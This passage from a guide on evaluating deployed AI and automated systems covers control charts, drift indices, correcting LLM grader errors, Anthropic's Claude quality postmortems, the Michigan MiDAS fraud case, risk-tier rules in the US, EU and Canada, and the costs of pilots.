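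A control chart can show whether performance has changed, but not whether it is good enough. If the software had always spoiled 9 per cent of passages, the chart's limits would be set around that rate and would trigger few alarms. The court therefore needs a fixed standard as well, such as an error rate of at most 5 per cent over each quarter. A quarter's 5,200 passages give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which is narrow enough to judge most results. The court should avoid recalculating the limits from the latest data every month, because a slow deterioration would then raise the limits along with the error rate.

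Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue for treating all auditing of deployed systems this way, as a statistical check on whether a system stays within set constraints. Their main example, COMPAS, also shows the limits of statistics. US courts have used this tool to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared how often the tool wrongly labelled black and white defendants as high-risk, and concluded that it discriminated. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. The dispute was about which measure of fairness to use, and more frequent monitoring would not have settled it.

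### Measuring drift

Grading takes time, and for some predictions the correct answer arrives months later or never. Information about inputs is usually available at once, so many organisations also track whether the inputs have changed. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides cases into categories and compares the current share of each category, a, with its share in a baseline period, b:

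PSI = Σ (a − b) × ln(a / b).

In this invented example, the court starts to hear more cases with interpreters:

| Type of hearing | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 70% | 60% | 0.015 | 3% |
| Several people often talk at once | 25% | 25% | 0 | 5% |
| Interpreted | 5% | 15% | 0.110 | 13% |

The index is 0.125, a moderate change by a rule of thumb from credit scoring, in which values below 0.1 are small and values above 0.25 are large. These cut-offs ignore sample size. With three categories and only 20 current hearings, the index would average about 0.1 by chance even if nothing had changed.

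In the example, the overall error rate rises from 4 to 5 per cent, although the software performs as well as before on each type of hearing. A change in inputs can also lower the error rate. If the share of interpreted hearings had instead fallen from 15 to 5 per cent, the index would still have been 0.125, but the error rate would have fallen from 5 to 4 per cent.

The index can also stay at zero while results get worse, for example because the vendor has replaced the model or the microphones are failing in every type of hearing. In other uses, the correct answer may change. A chatbot for benefits claimants may get the same questions as last year and keep giving the same answers after the rules have changed. A high index is therefore a reason to grade more cases in the categories that have grown, but only the grades can justify a rollback.

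Users also change their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), which describes methods used at Google. A test set from the first month may therefore no longer resemble what people ask in the second year.

### Automated graders and their errors

People can grade 400 passages a week, but not the 100,000 answers a service produces each day, so many organisations use a second language model to grade outputs against written criteria. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend validating these graders against human judgement and preferably choosing one from a different model family than the system it grades. Related models may share blind spots, in which case the grader would miss the system's errors.

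The share of outputs that a grader flags isn't the error rate, because the grader misses some errors and flags some good outputs. Let f be the share it flags, s the share of real errors it catches and c the share of good outputs it clears. The true error rate e then satisfies

f = s × e + (1 − c)(1 − e), so e = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

If the grader flags 8 per cent of outputs, catches 80 per cent of real errors and clears 95 per cent of good outputs, the true error rate is

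(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75 = 0.04,

or 4 per cent. Out of 1,000 outputs, 40 contain errors, and the grader flags 32 of them. It also flags 48 of the 960 good ones. Sixty per cent of its flags are therefore false alarms, and a team that corrected every flagged output automatically would spoil more good answers than it repaired bad ones.

The correction depends heavily on c, because most outputs are good. If the grader actually clears 94 per cent of good outputs, the estimate falls to 2.7 per cent, and if it clears 96 per cent, the estimate rises to 5.3 per cent. People have to grade about 1,800 good outputs to estimate c to within one percentage point. If this grader flagged fewer than 5 per cent of outputs, the estimate would be negative, which would suggest that the assumed value of c is wrong or that the sample is too small.

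The values of s and c can also change when the system changes. Suppose the share of flagged outputs rises from 8 to 11 per cent after an update. With the old values, the formula gives an error rate of 8 per cent, double the earlier rate. But the flagged share would rise by the same amount with no change in the error rate if the new version's style led the grader to clear 92 per cent of good outputs instead of 95.

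People should therefore keep grading random samples of both flagged and unflagged outputs. If 40 per cent of the sampled flagged outputs and 0.9 per cent of the sampled unflagged ones are wrong, the estimated overall error rate is 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × 0.009, again about 4 per cent. This method doesn't rely on old values of s and c. Reading only the flagged outputs saves time, but the team can't find the errors that the grader misses.

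### Holdouts, incidents, overrides and complaints

Deployers have other sources of evidence besides graded samples, and each has a blind spot:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Whether the system still improves results | Rare faults and sudden changes |
| Incident reports | Serious failures and often their causes | Failures that nobody noticed or reported |
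| Override rate | Outputs that staff rejected or changed | Wrong outputs that staff accepted |
| User complaints | Problems that nobody thought to test for | People who gave up, or believed a wrong answer |

A random holdout reveals changes slowly. If the court handles 20 hearings a week without the software, it needs about ten weeks to detect a two-minute saving, so it won't quickly notice that a recent update made the software worse.

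Incident reports depend on someone recognising an incident, so they can miss some harm. If a system slightly disadvantages thousands of people, none of them may be able to tell from their own case. Public databases of AI incidents also each apply their own criteria, and participants in NIST's workshops thought reporting depended too much on news coverage.

An override rate can fall because the software makes fewer errors or because clerks miss more of them. Suppose ten in every 100 drafts contain an error and clerks correct six of them, an override rate of 6 per cent. A year later, the software makes as many errors as before, but tired clerks correct only three. The override rate has halved, while the number of errors in the official record has risen from four to seven per 100 drafts. To find out why the rate fell, the court can compare drafts with the audio or repeat its test with planted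 errors.

Complaints arrive late and come from an unrepresentative group. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues said that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues consider complaints and serious incidents insufficient on their own for AI in health, where a person given bad advice may not find out until harm has occurred. But complaints can reveal faults that a vendor missed in testing, as Anthropic has found twice.

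### Two declines in Claude's quality

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes faults that made its Claude models worse for some users in August and early September:

- From 5 August, the company's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. After a routine change to the way the system distributed traffic, the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour of 31 August.
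- On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers made Claude occasionally choose very unlikely words or characters. English answers might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and computer code might contain obvious errors.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The system sometimes discarded the most probable word. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault, and engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

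Anthropic used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small initial releases, but these didn't reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still answer a test question correctly. The tests were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' reports were confusing because the faults had different symptoms and affected different people. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server, so some people got many poor answers while others had no trouble. Reports increased sharply on 29 August, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic.

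The early stage would not have shown on the court's control chart either. Even if every misdirected request had produced an error, a share of 0.8 per cent would have raised the error rate only from 4 to 4.8 per cent. Scoring each group of servers separately makes such a fault much easier to find, because traffic from working servers no longer dilutes it. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users. Deployers' exposure also depends on where they buy access. The share of misdirected Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service, so customers there faced far less of this fault than those who bought the same model directly.

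Quality declined again in spring 2026, this time in the programming assistant Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break. Because of a bug, the software cleared it on every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to limit text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100.

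The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. When engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 per cent drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. According to InfoQ (2026), it also escaped notice because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle and because Anthropic's staff and the public were using different versions of the product.

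The continuous tests promised in September would probably not have prevented this. The faults were in the product around the models, and the models and the servers that ran them were unaffected. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that a model is unchanged even when the system a customer uses has become worse.

Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, found evidence of the decline in her own records. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but that the symptoms match closely. Other deployers can use her method without having correct answers to check the output against. A company can track how many files an agent reads before its first edit and investigate when the number falls, although a better model might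 also need to read fewer files.

### When to test again

The deployer should decide beforehand which changes trigger new tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | The benchmark and a replay of recent inputs, then a small phase of live use |
| Changed prompt or setting | The benchmark, and the user test if outputs look different to users |
| New group of users | The user test, with separate results for the new group |
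| New task | Every stage from the benchmark on |
| Alarm on the control chart or a serious incident | The earliest stage that could have revealed the cause |

Earlier results are very weak evidence of how well a system will do a new task. If a court that uses software to transcribe hearings also wants it to summarise them, the software's transcription record can't show whether its summaries will leave out a key argument.

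Prompt changes need testing even when they look minor. After the spring decline, Anthropic decided to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Small declines are hard to detect without many tasks. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 87 per cent requires nearly 1,800 independent tasks for each version, so a benchmark with 200 tasks would probably miss it.

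The court should also run a fixed set of passages every week, through the same provider and with the same settings as its live hearings, to detect changes it doesn't know about. In August 2025 even the vendor didn't know its servers were at fault. If the scores change when the court has changed nothing, it can ask the vendor why. Approval should expire after a set period, such as a year, in case many small changes have added up without any of them triggering a test.

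### Quality-assurance surveillance plans

US agencies that buy services write many of these decisions into a quality-assurance surveillance plan, which sets out what they will check, how, and against what standard. A 2025 memo from the White House budget office calls for such plans in AI purchases, with measurable outcomes and a more active role for government staff. A plan for the court might include the following:

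| Subject | Standard | Check | If the standard isn't met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed transcripts | Errors that change the meaning in at most 5% of passages per quarter | 400 random passages a week | Reduce use until the cause is fixed |
| Clerks' review | Clerks correct at least three-quarters of planted errors | A test every six months | Retrain clerks or reduce their workload |
| Speed | 95% of drafts ready within an hour | The system's log | Reduce the vendor's fee |
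| Updates | 14 days' notice of any change | Fixed passages every week | Return to the previous version |

The plan should use the control limit of 6.9 per cent as a trigger for investigation. A single week at 5.5 per cent doesn't show that the vendor has broken the 5 per cent standard, and a contract that treated it as a breach would lead to disputes over whether the result was due to chance.

Ho and colleagues explain that federal purchasing rules allow either the agency or the vendor to write the plan, and require contractors to keep evidence that their service meets the contract's quality requirements. They consider it an advantage that vendors bear much of the burden, because agencies have few staff for evaluation. However, a vendor that writes its own plan has reason to choose standards it can easily meet. The court can leave the vendor much of the work, but should choose the measures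 itself, draw the random sample and grade at least part of it. (It also needs access to the logs, which the contract has to guarantee.)

### Measures that leave out accuracy

A plan with clear targets is still worth little if it measures the wrong things. Ho and colleagues give the example of the Automated Targeting System, which US Customs and Border Protection uses to identify travellers and cargo that may be a threat. In a budget filing, apparently from 2020, the Department of Homeland Security reported on the following measures:

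- the share of time the system was running
- the number of shipments examined each year
- savings from retiring old equipment
- the value of the narcotics seized
- the number of travellers denied boarding before departure

The department exceeded its target on every metric. None of the metrics measured the system's accuracy, how often it flagged harmless people or shipments, or whether its warnings came in time.

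Examinations and seizures can both increase while the targeting gets worse. Suppose officers examine 1,000 flagged shipments one year and find drugs in 50, then examine 2,000 the next year and find drugs in 60. The share of flags that were right has fallen from 5 to 3 per cent. To estimate what the system misses, officers would also have to examine a random sample of the shipments it didn't flag. The filing shows that a department could meet every target it reported without giving any evidence of the system's accuracy. It doesn't prove that the system was inaccurate, or that nobody measured accuracy elsewhere.

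Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned two reasons for such choices. People tend to measure whatever they already have data on, which researchers call the streetlight effect. And by Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. An agency already counts examinations and seizures, and officers can raise the number of examinations by opening more containers.

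### Compliance data and evaluation

Reports that a regulator requires can be accurate and still be poor evidence of how well a system works. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument using driverless cars. Under California's earlier rules, companies testing these cars reported their test mileage and each "disengagement", when a car left autonomous mode. Dividing disengagements by mileage gives a kind of override rate, which people could easily use to rank the companies. But a company that tested on quiet roads would report fewer disengagements than one that tested in city traffic, even if its cars were worse. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes the reports as records of individual companies' activity, not as comparisons between them.

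The federal crash reports have a different weakness. Companies must report certain crashes, but the reports don't include how far their cars have driven, and one crash may appear in several reports. A company with more cars on the road will usually have more crashes, so crash counts alone can't show which system is safer. Lin and colleagues regard studies that relate crashes to miles driven as stronger evidence. One such study covered 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Even with mileage data, a comparison with human drivers is fair only if both drove on similar roads in similar conditions.

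The same mistake is easy to make with office software. Suppose one courthouse reports 12 transcription incidents a month from 1,600 hearings, and another reports four from 400. The first has more incidents but a lower rate, 0.75 per cent compared with 1 per cent. Even this comparison may be wrong, because the first courthouse may hear simpler cases or its staff may report fewer of the errors they find. Following one courthouse over time avoids some of these problems, but training staff to report incidents could double the number of reports without any change in the software.

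Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement that connects the data to the claim someone wants to make. It specifies the quality to be measured, the number of uses or miles that the events come from, the conditions to which the claim applies, how people record events, who has access to the data, and who chooses the comparison. The proposal is conceptual and nobody has yet tested it in a deployment, and filling in the contract wouldn't by itself improve the data. Its most practical advice is that a deployer should decide what to record before launch, because some information is impossible to recover later. Unless the court records which version drafted each transcript and how many hearings of each type there were, it can't calculate a year later whether an update made incidents more common, even if it can still count them.

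## Matching the tests to the risk

Few deployers could afford to put every AI system through every stage from benchmarks to quality assurance, and for many systems doing so would waste money. The tests a deployer must run, and how strict the pass marks are, should depend on how much harm the system could do and to whom.

### Six risk factors

| Factor | Low risk | High risk | What high risk calls for |
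|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A clumsy sentence in an email | A false accusation or a wrong diagnosis | More test cases, and a separate limit for grave errors |
| Reversibility | Someone can rewrite the draft | A family loses its home | A silent trial before anyone is exposed |
| Scale | A team of ten | Every claimant in a state | A phased rollout and a control chart |
| Autonomy | A person writes the final version | Nobody reviews the output | Tests of the system without a reviewer, and a way to stop it |
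| Visibility of errors | The user notices at once | Nobody may ever find out | Graded random samples of live cases |
| Who is affected | Trained staff | People who can't easily object | Separate results for each group, and tests of the appeal process |

The factors matter most in combination. If a payroll system pays nobody, the harm is severe, but staff notice the same day and the employer can pay them the next. A system that fails to tell one claimant in 50 about an allowance does less harm to each person affected, but the error can go on for years because people don't complain about money they have never heard of. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) lists AI that silently declines to act as a risk in M-25-21, its 2025 memo on federal agencies' use of AI. To find such errors, evaluators have to sample cases in which the system did nothing.

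The number of test cases also depends on how severe an error would be. By the 3/n rule, a deployer that can tolerate a grave error only once in 1,000 uses needs about 3,000 test cases without a grave error.

The content of the tests depends on how the system might fail. Zhou sorts the failures of language models in regulated software into six categories and suggests a kind of test for each:

- questions with verified answers, for factual errors
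- requests the system should refuse, for harmful or out-of-scope advice
- attempts to extract private data, for privacy and security
- comparisons between groups of people, for bias
- the same tests after every update, for instability
- hostile prompts, for misuse

A drafting aid and a medical chatbot might both need all six, but with very different pass marks.

### Michigan's fraud-detection system

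In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to compare claimants' records with employers' and accuse people of fraud, usually without staff review. The system sent suspects a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and failure to reply could lead to a finding of fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

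All six factors were high. Some people went bankrupt, which a later refund couldn't undo. The system made tens of thousands of accusations. People who never saw the questionnaire couldn't point out a mistake. The people accused had also recently lost their jobs, so few could afford a lawyer.

The agency reviewed the fraud accusations from the first two years and found that about 85 per cent of some 40,000 fully automated ones were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of about 22,600 in which staff had played some part. Human involvement may have helped, or staff may have handled clearer cases, but 44 per cent is still an appalling error rate for accusations of fraud.

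A very small test would have exposed the fault. The agency could have first run MiDAS without acting on its accusations, then picked 20 of them at random and checked them by hand. Since 85 per cent of accusations were wrong, the chance that fewer than ten of the 20 would be wrong is below 1 in 10,000. A benchmark made up only of known frauds could have missed the problem, because it would have measured how many frauds the system caught, not how many honest people it accused.

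MiDAS largely applied rules that people had written, such as one that spread a worker's income evenly over several months. OMB's definition of AI and the EU's AI Act both exclude systems that follow only human-written rules, but Canada's directive on automated decisions covers them. A deployer should not decide whether to test a system based on whether it counts as AI, because the simplicity of MiDAS's rules did not reduce the harm to the people it accused.

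### Four tier systems

A risk tier groups deployments by possible harm and attaches a set of required tests to each group. Three governments use such tiers, and Ho and colleagues propose a fourth scheme:

| Scheme | Who must follow it | What leads to stricter duties | What those duties include |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memo M-25-21 | Federal agencies | AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | Testing before launch, an impact assessment, monitoring, appeals |
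| EU AI Act | Vendors and deployers | A listed use such as hiring or benefits, or a safety role in a regulated product | Vendors test against preset thresholds, and deployers monitor use |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | The score on a questionnaire, which gives Level I, II, III or IV | Outside expert review from Level II, a human final decision from Level III |
| Ho and colleagues | Nobody yet | The stakes and priority of the project | Quality-assurance plans, then pilots or randomised trials |

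The US memo has only one special category, "high-impact". It presumes that some uses, including medical diagnosis, hiring, decisions on benefits and the detection of benefit fraud, are high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. Before launch, the agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it can't see inside a vendor's product, it can query the product and observe the answers. It must also compare the expected benefits with existing practice, and someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the impact assessment. OMB sets no pass marks or sample sizes and doesn't require a control group, so a weak test can satisfy the memo.

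Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The agency should still let people opt out where possible and apply the practices where practicable. The exemption is sensible for a trial on closed files, but in a pilot on real claims it relaxes the rules when the agency knows least about what the system will do.

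Under the AI Act, most of the testing falls to the vendor. It must test a high-risk system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set beforehand, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Act doesn't require the deployer to run a local benchmark or a pilot, so a benefits office could comply without measuring how well the system works on its own claims. (Its rules on regulatory sandboxes are separate.)

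The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. A vendor that promises its product "will comply" may therefore not have run the tests yet.

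Canada's scheme gives the most weight to reversibility. At Level I, the effects of a decision are minor, brief and reversible, and at Level IV they are very serious and irreversible. All levels require checks for bias and monitoring of results. From Level II, at least one outside expert must review the system, and Level IV normally requires two. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. A questionnaire determines the level, and good answers about safeguards can lower the score by 15 per cent. This reduction can move a system with a raw score of 55 per cent from Level III to Level II, where it can make decisions without a person. Lowering the level this way is reasonable only if someone has tested whether the safeguards work.

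Ho and colleagues tie their tiers most closely to evaluation methods. Every AI project would report performance indicators once a year. Projects in a middle tier would be monitored more actively under a quality-assurance surveillance plan, with the vendor doing much of the work, but the proposal doesn't define which projects belong there. High-stakes projects would get a rigorous pilot or randomised trial. Randomised trials are unsuited to some severe risks. A trial can show that a system improves average results but be far too small to rule out a rise in rare harms, as the Penda trial in Kenya was for hospital admissions and deaths.

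Agencies are far from the top tier. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reported 26 AI applications affecting people's rights in 2024, and Ho and colleagues found that the department's evaluation plan for 2025 included none of them.

### Technical standards

None of these laws explains in detail how to carry out a test. International standards bodies have begun to fill the gap:

| Document | Subject | Status |
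|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Testing AI-based systems | Published in 2020 |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring how well models classify | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 25058 | Evaluating the quality of AI systems | Published in 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessments | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Applying software-testing standards to AI | Published in 2025 |
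| Other parts of ISO/IEC 42119 | Verification and validation, red-teaming | Drafts at the end of 2025 |
| European standards for the AI Act | Risk management, accuracy and other duties | Mostly drafts at the end of 2025 |

"TR" marks a technical report, which only gives information, and "TS" marks a technical specification, which experts publish before they have agreed on a full standard. So most of the documents on testing are not yet full international standards. NIST's guide to automated benchmarks also first appeared as a draft.

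The published documents help a deployer choose measures and organise tests, but they don't set a pass mark for a benefits chatbot or a court's transcription software. A vendor may advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which shows that an auditor has examined how the company manages AI but is no evidence that a particular product works.

### When deployers choose their own tier

Critics object that organisations assign their own risk tiers and so can avoid the tests. US evidence partly supports this objection. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum practices for each high-impact use of AI or stop using it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 445 of the more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories were high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information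 about risk. Agencies may have run tests that they didn't report, and they began publishing the inventories before the deadline. Even so, the public can't judge unreported tests.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* shows that results varied widely between agencies after the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was not complete. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. Some of this relabelling is reasonable, since the two uses that the Energy Department relabelled were general-purpose Copilot products.

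Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer may waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must base the waiver on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew it every year. FedScoop found only one waiver in use. It exempted a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, though the Energy Department didn't classify the tool as high-impact anyway. The small number isn't very reassuring, because an agency can avoid the same tests more easily by deciding that a use isn't high-impact.

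FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies made that determination for 110 uses in the presumed categories. Many argued that the AI was not a "principal basis" for the agency's decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to establish whether AI is part of the decision process at all. Her test is clearer, though it would also cover many minor uses. Of the uses labelled high-risk in 2024 that Brookings could match to 2025, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice.

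The usual argument for a lower tier is that a person reviews the output. In August 2026, the federal personnel office advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Such a tool then doesn't need testing before launch. The EU's AI Act lists the evaluation of job candidates as a high-risk use. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that DHS also relies on human review to avoid the high-impact label, and that this defence is a fallacy.

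OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Human review may also be required but not carried out. An official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

An agency can measure how much its staff depend on the system by giving officials closed files with recommendations that vary at random. If officials approve 70 per cent of applicants after a favourable recommendation and 40 per cent after an unfavourable one, the recommendation changes the result in about 30 cases out of 100. The agency couldn't then credibly claim that its officials decide independently. Dependence will differ between deployments. Caseworkers in the Nava experiment often followed wrong suggestions on easy questions, while clinicians in the Penda trial ignored much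 good advice.

A second opinion on the risk tier also helps. The Small Business Administration ran a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, and its managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency's inspector general disagreed (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*), and the agency accepted a recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses. After what happened in Michigan, there seems to be little reason to put this kind of fraud detection in a low tier.

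Agencies probably have to assign risk levels to their own uses, because no central office could examine thousands of them in depth. This works better if the agency publishes its reasons and someone outside the project can overrule it. DHS has moved in the other direction with a September 2026 directive that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a prohibition (Wilkinson, 2026, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a rule with "its own off switch" is no rule at all. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still protect the minimum practices, but they might not protect prohibitions that exist only in the DHS directive.

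### What a pilot is worth

For deployments whose errors cost only money, a simple calculation can help decide how much to test. Suppose a tool makes 100,000 decisions a year, there is a 10 per cent chance that it adds one percentage point of error, and each error costs $500. If a pilot would catch the problem 80 per cent of the time, it saves an expected

100,000 × 0.01 × $500 × 0.10 × 0.80 = $40,000 a year.

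At 10,000 decisions a year, the same pilot saves only $4,000.

However, an 80 per cent chance of catching the problem is expensive. If staff make errors in 4 per cent of cases, detecting a rise to 5 per cent takes about 6,700 cases with the tool and 6,700 without it. The larger organisation handles that many in seven weeks. If expert grading takes ten minutes a case and costs $30 an hour, the total is about $67,000, so the pilot pays for itself in less than two years.

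The smaller organisation would need more than a year's cases to detect a one-point rise. It can still test for a larger problem, since detecting a rise from 4 to 9 per cent takes only about 380 cases in each group and $3,800 of grading. Even if such a rise has only a 2 per cent chance of happening, catching it four times out of five is worth $4,000 a year. A small deployer should therefore run a small pilot and accept that it will probably miss a one-point rise.

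Quality assurance also affects the pilot's value. Suppose checks after launch would reveal the problem within three months and the deployer could then fix it. The pilot would prevent only those three months of errors, which reduces its value from $40,000 a year to $10,000 in total. Good monitoring can therefore replace much of a pilot when errors cost little and can be reversed, but not when they are irreversible.

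### The cost of delay

Testing also delays benefits, and the calculation should include the cost of that delay. Suppose the tool saves two minutes per decision, worth $1 at the same hourly rate. Waiting six months before using it at all would cost the larger organisation $50,000, more than the pilot saves in a year. In a seven-week randomised pilot, half the cases get the tool straight away, so the delay costs only about $6,700. Delay is therefore a strong objection to long waits for approval, but a weak one to short trials while a tool is being introduced. If the deployer can't train everyone at once, choosing at random who goes first adds no further delay.

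Ho and colleagues acknowledge a real risk of procedure for its own sake, but reply that evaluation can also speed up innovation because it makes vendors compete on demonstrated performance instead of marketing and shows buyers sooner which tools work. The argument is plausible, but they offer no evidence that tested tools spread faster.

In medicine, delay can cause irreversible harm. If a warning system would prevent one death a month, a six-month wait would result in six preventable deaths. But before the trial, nobody knows whether it would prevent any, and it might cause some by distracting staff. A promising tool should therefore get a fast trial with a rule for ending it early. OMB's waiver for cases where a test would increase overall risk also makes sense here, if the agency has evidence for the claimed benefit.

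### Minimum tests whatever the sum

The calculation is inadequate when a system can take away someone's liberty, health or income. It adds up gains and losses across everyone, so 100,000 small savings can outweigh severe harm to a few people, even though those who benefit don't compensate those who lose. It also makes protection depend on the size of the organisation. The pilot is worth a tenth as much at 10,000 decisions as at 100,000, but each claimant faces the same extra risk of a wrong decision.

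The inputs are also doubtful. Nobody can put a sensible price on a wrongful detention, and the deployer often doesn't pay for the harm anyway. The 10 per cent chance of a problem is a guess by people who may want to launch the tool, and only testing can replace that guess with evidence. If Michigan's agency had estimated a small chance of error, it would have calculated that testing wasn't worthwhile, even though a test would have shown that the estimate was wrong.

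Agencies also have a legal reason to test. Ho and colleagues point out that due process, the US constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, obliges them to ensure a tolerable average level of accuracy. An agency can't know whether it meets that duty unless it has measured its errors.

A reasonable minimum would include a test comparing the system with current practice on local cases, a manual check of randomly chosen adverse decisions before they take effect, a test of whether reviewers catch planted errors, and a working appeal process. Most of this is cheap. Whether to add a larger trial can still depend on cost.

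### Three deployments compared

The table below is the author's illustration, not a published standard. It takes three systems in a benefits office through every stage:

| Stage | Internal drafting aid | Caseworker assistant | System that decides without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Drafts emails that staff edit | Answers caseworkers' questions about benefit rules | Approves or refuses claims |
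| Benchmark | 50 past emails; at least 45 need only light editing | 400 past questions; at least 90% right | 3,000 past claims; no more errors than staff made, overall or in any large group |
| User test | Five staff for a week; fix whatever stops their work | 20 caseworkers and 80 planted errors; they reject at least 60 | 30 claimants; at least 27 understand a refusal and can appeal |
| Sandbox or silent trial | It can't open confidential files | Two weeks of live questions with answers hidden; at least 88% right | 6,000 live claims with outputs hidden; a rise of more than 1 point in wrongful refusals ruled out |
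| Pilot | Only if the purchase depends on saving time | 1,600 cases with it and 1,600 without; a loss of more than 3 points of accuracy ruled out | Randomised, with staff confirming every refusal; no rise in wrongful refusals and faster payments |
| Rollout | Everyone at once | One more office each month; pause if a wrong answer costs someone a payment | Approvals first; refusals after 3,000 in a row without a grave error |
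| Monitoring | Complaints, and 50 emails a quarter; review if more than five are unusable | 100 answers a week, with a control chart; planted errors twice a year | 400 decisions a week, with results by group and successful appeals; staff take over above the control limit |

The drafting aid needs little testing because staff see each mistake and can correct it before anyone else is affected. The user test matters most for the caseworker assistant, because a wrong answer does harm only if the caseworker accepts it. The sample size for its pilot comes from the non-inferiority formula. If accuracy is 90 per cent in both groups, ruling out a 3-percentage-point loss in accuracy takes about 1,570 independent cases in each group.

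In the third deployment, the user tests are done with claimants, because nobody in the office will catch errors on their behalf. Approvals come first because a wrong approval costs the office money, while a wrong refusal may leave someone unable to pay the rent. The run of 3,000 refusals comes from applying the 3/n rule to a target of fewer than 1 grave error in 1,000.

Some rules would forbid the last step. At Canada's Levels III and IV, the system could prepare a refusal but a person would have to decide, and EU data-protection law restricts decisions made without human involvement. Those limits are reasonable, but the Michigan review shows that they can't replace the tests.

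A deployment can also move to a higher tier without any change to the software. If staff begin to use the drafting aid for refusal letters and copy the reasons it suggests, it becomes a caseworker assistant that nobody has tested. The DHS directive encourages offices to share AI models, and Bowman warns that a model reviewed for one mission may end up being used for another. OMB treats a significant change of purpose as a modification that can make earlier evaluations misleading. The office should check every few months what people use each tool for, and run any missing tests before a new use continues.

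## How the institution shapes the evaluation

Two organisations can buy the same product for the same purpose, with the same possible harm, and still need different tests. Take a city court and a rural court that both want the transcription software:

| What differs | City court | Rural court | Effect on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | One hearing in five has an interpreter | One hearing in 50 has an interpreter | The city court needs a separate pass mark for interpreted hearings |
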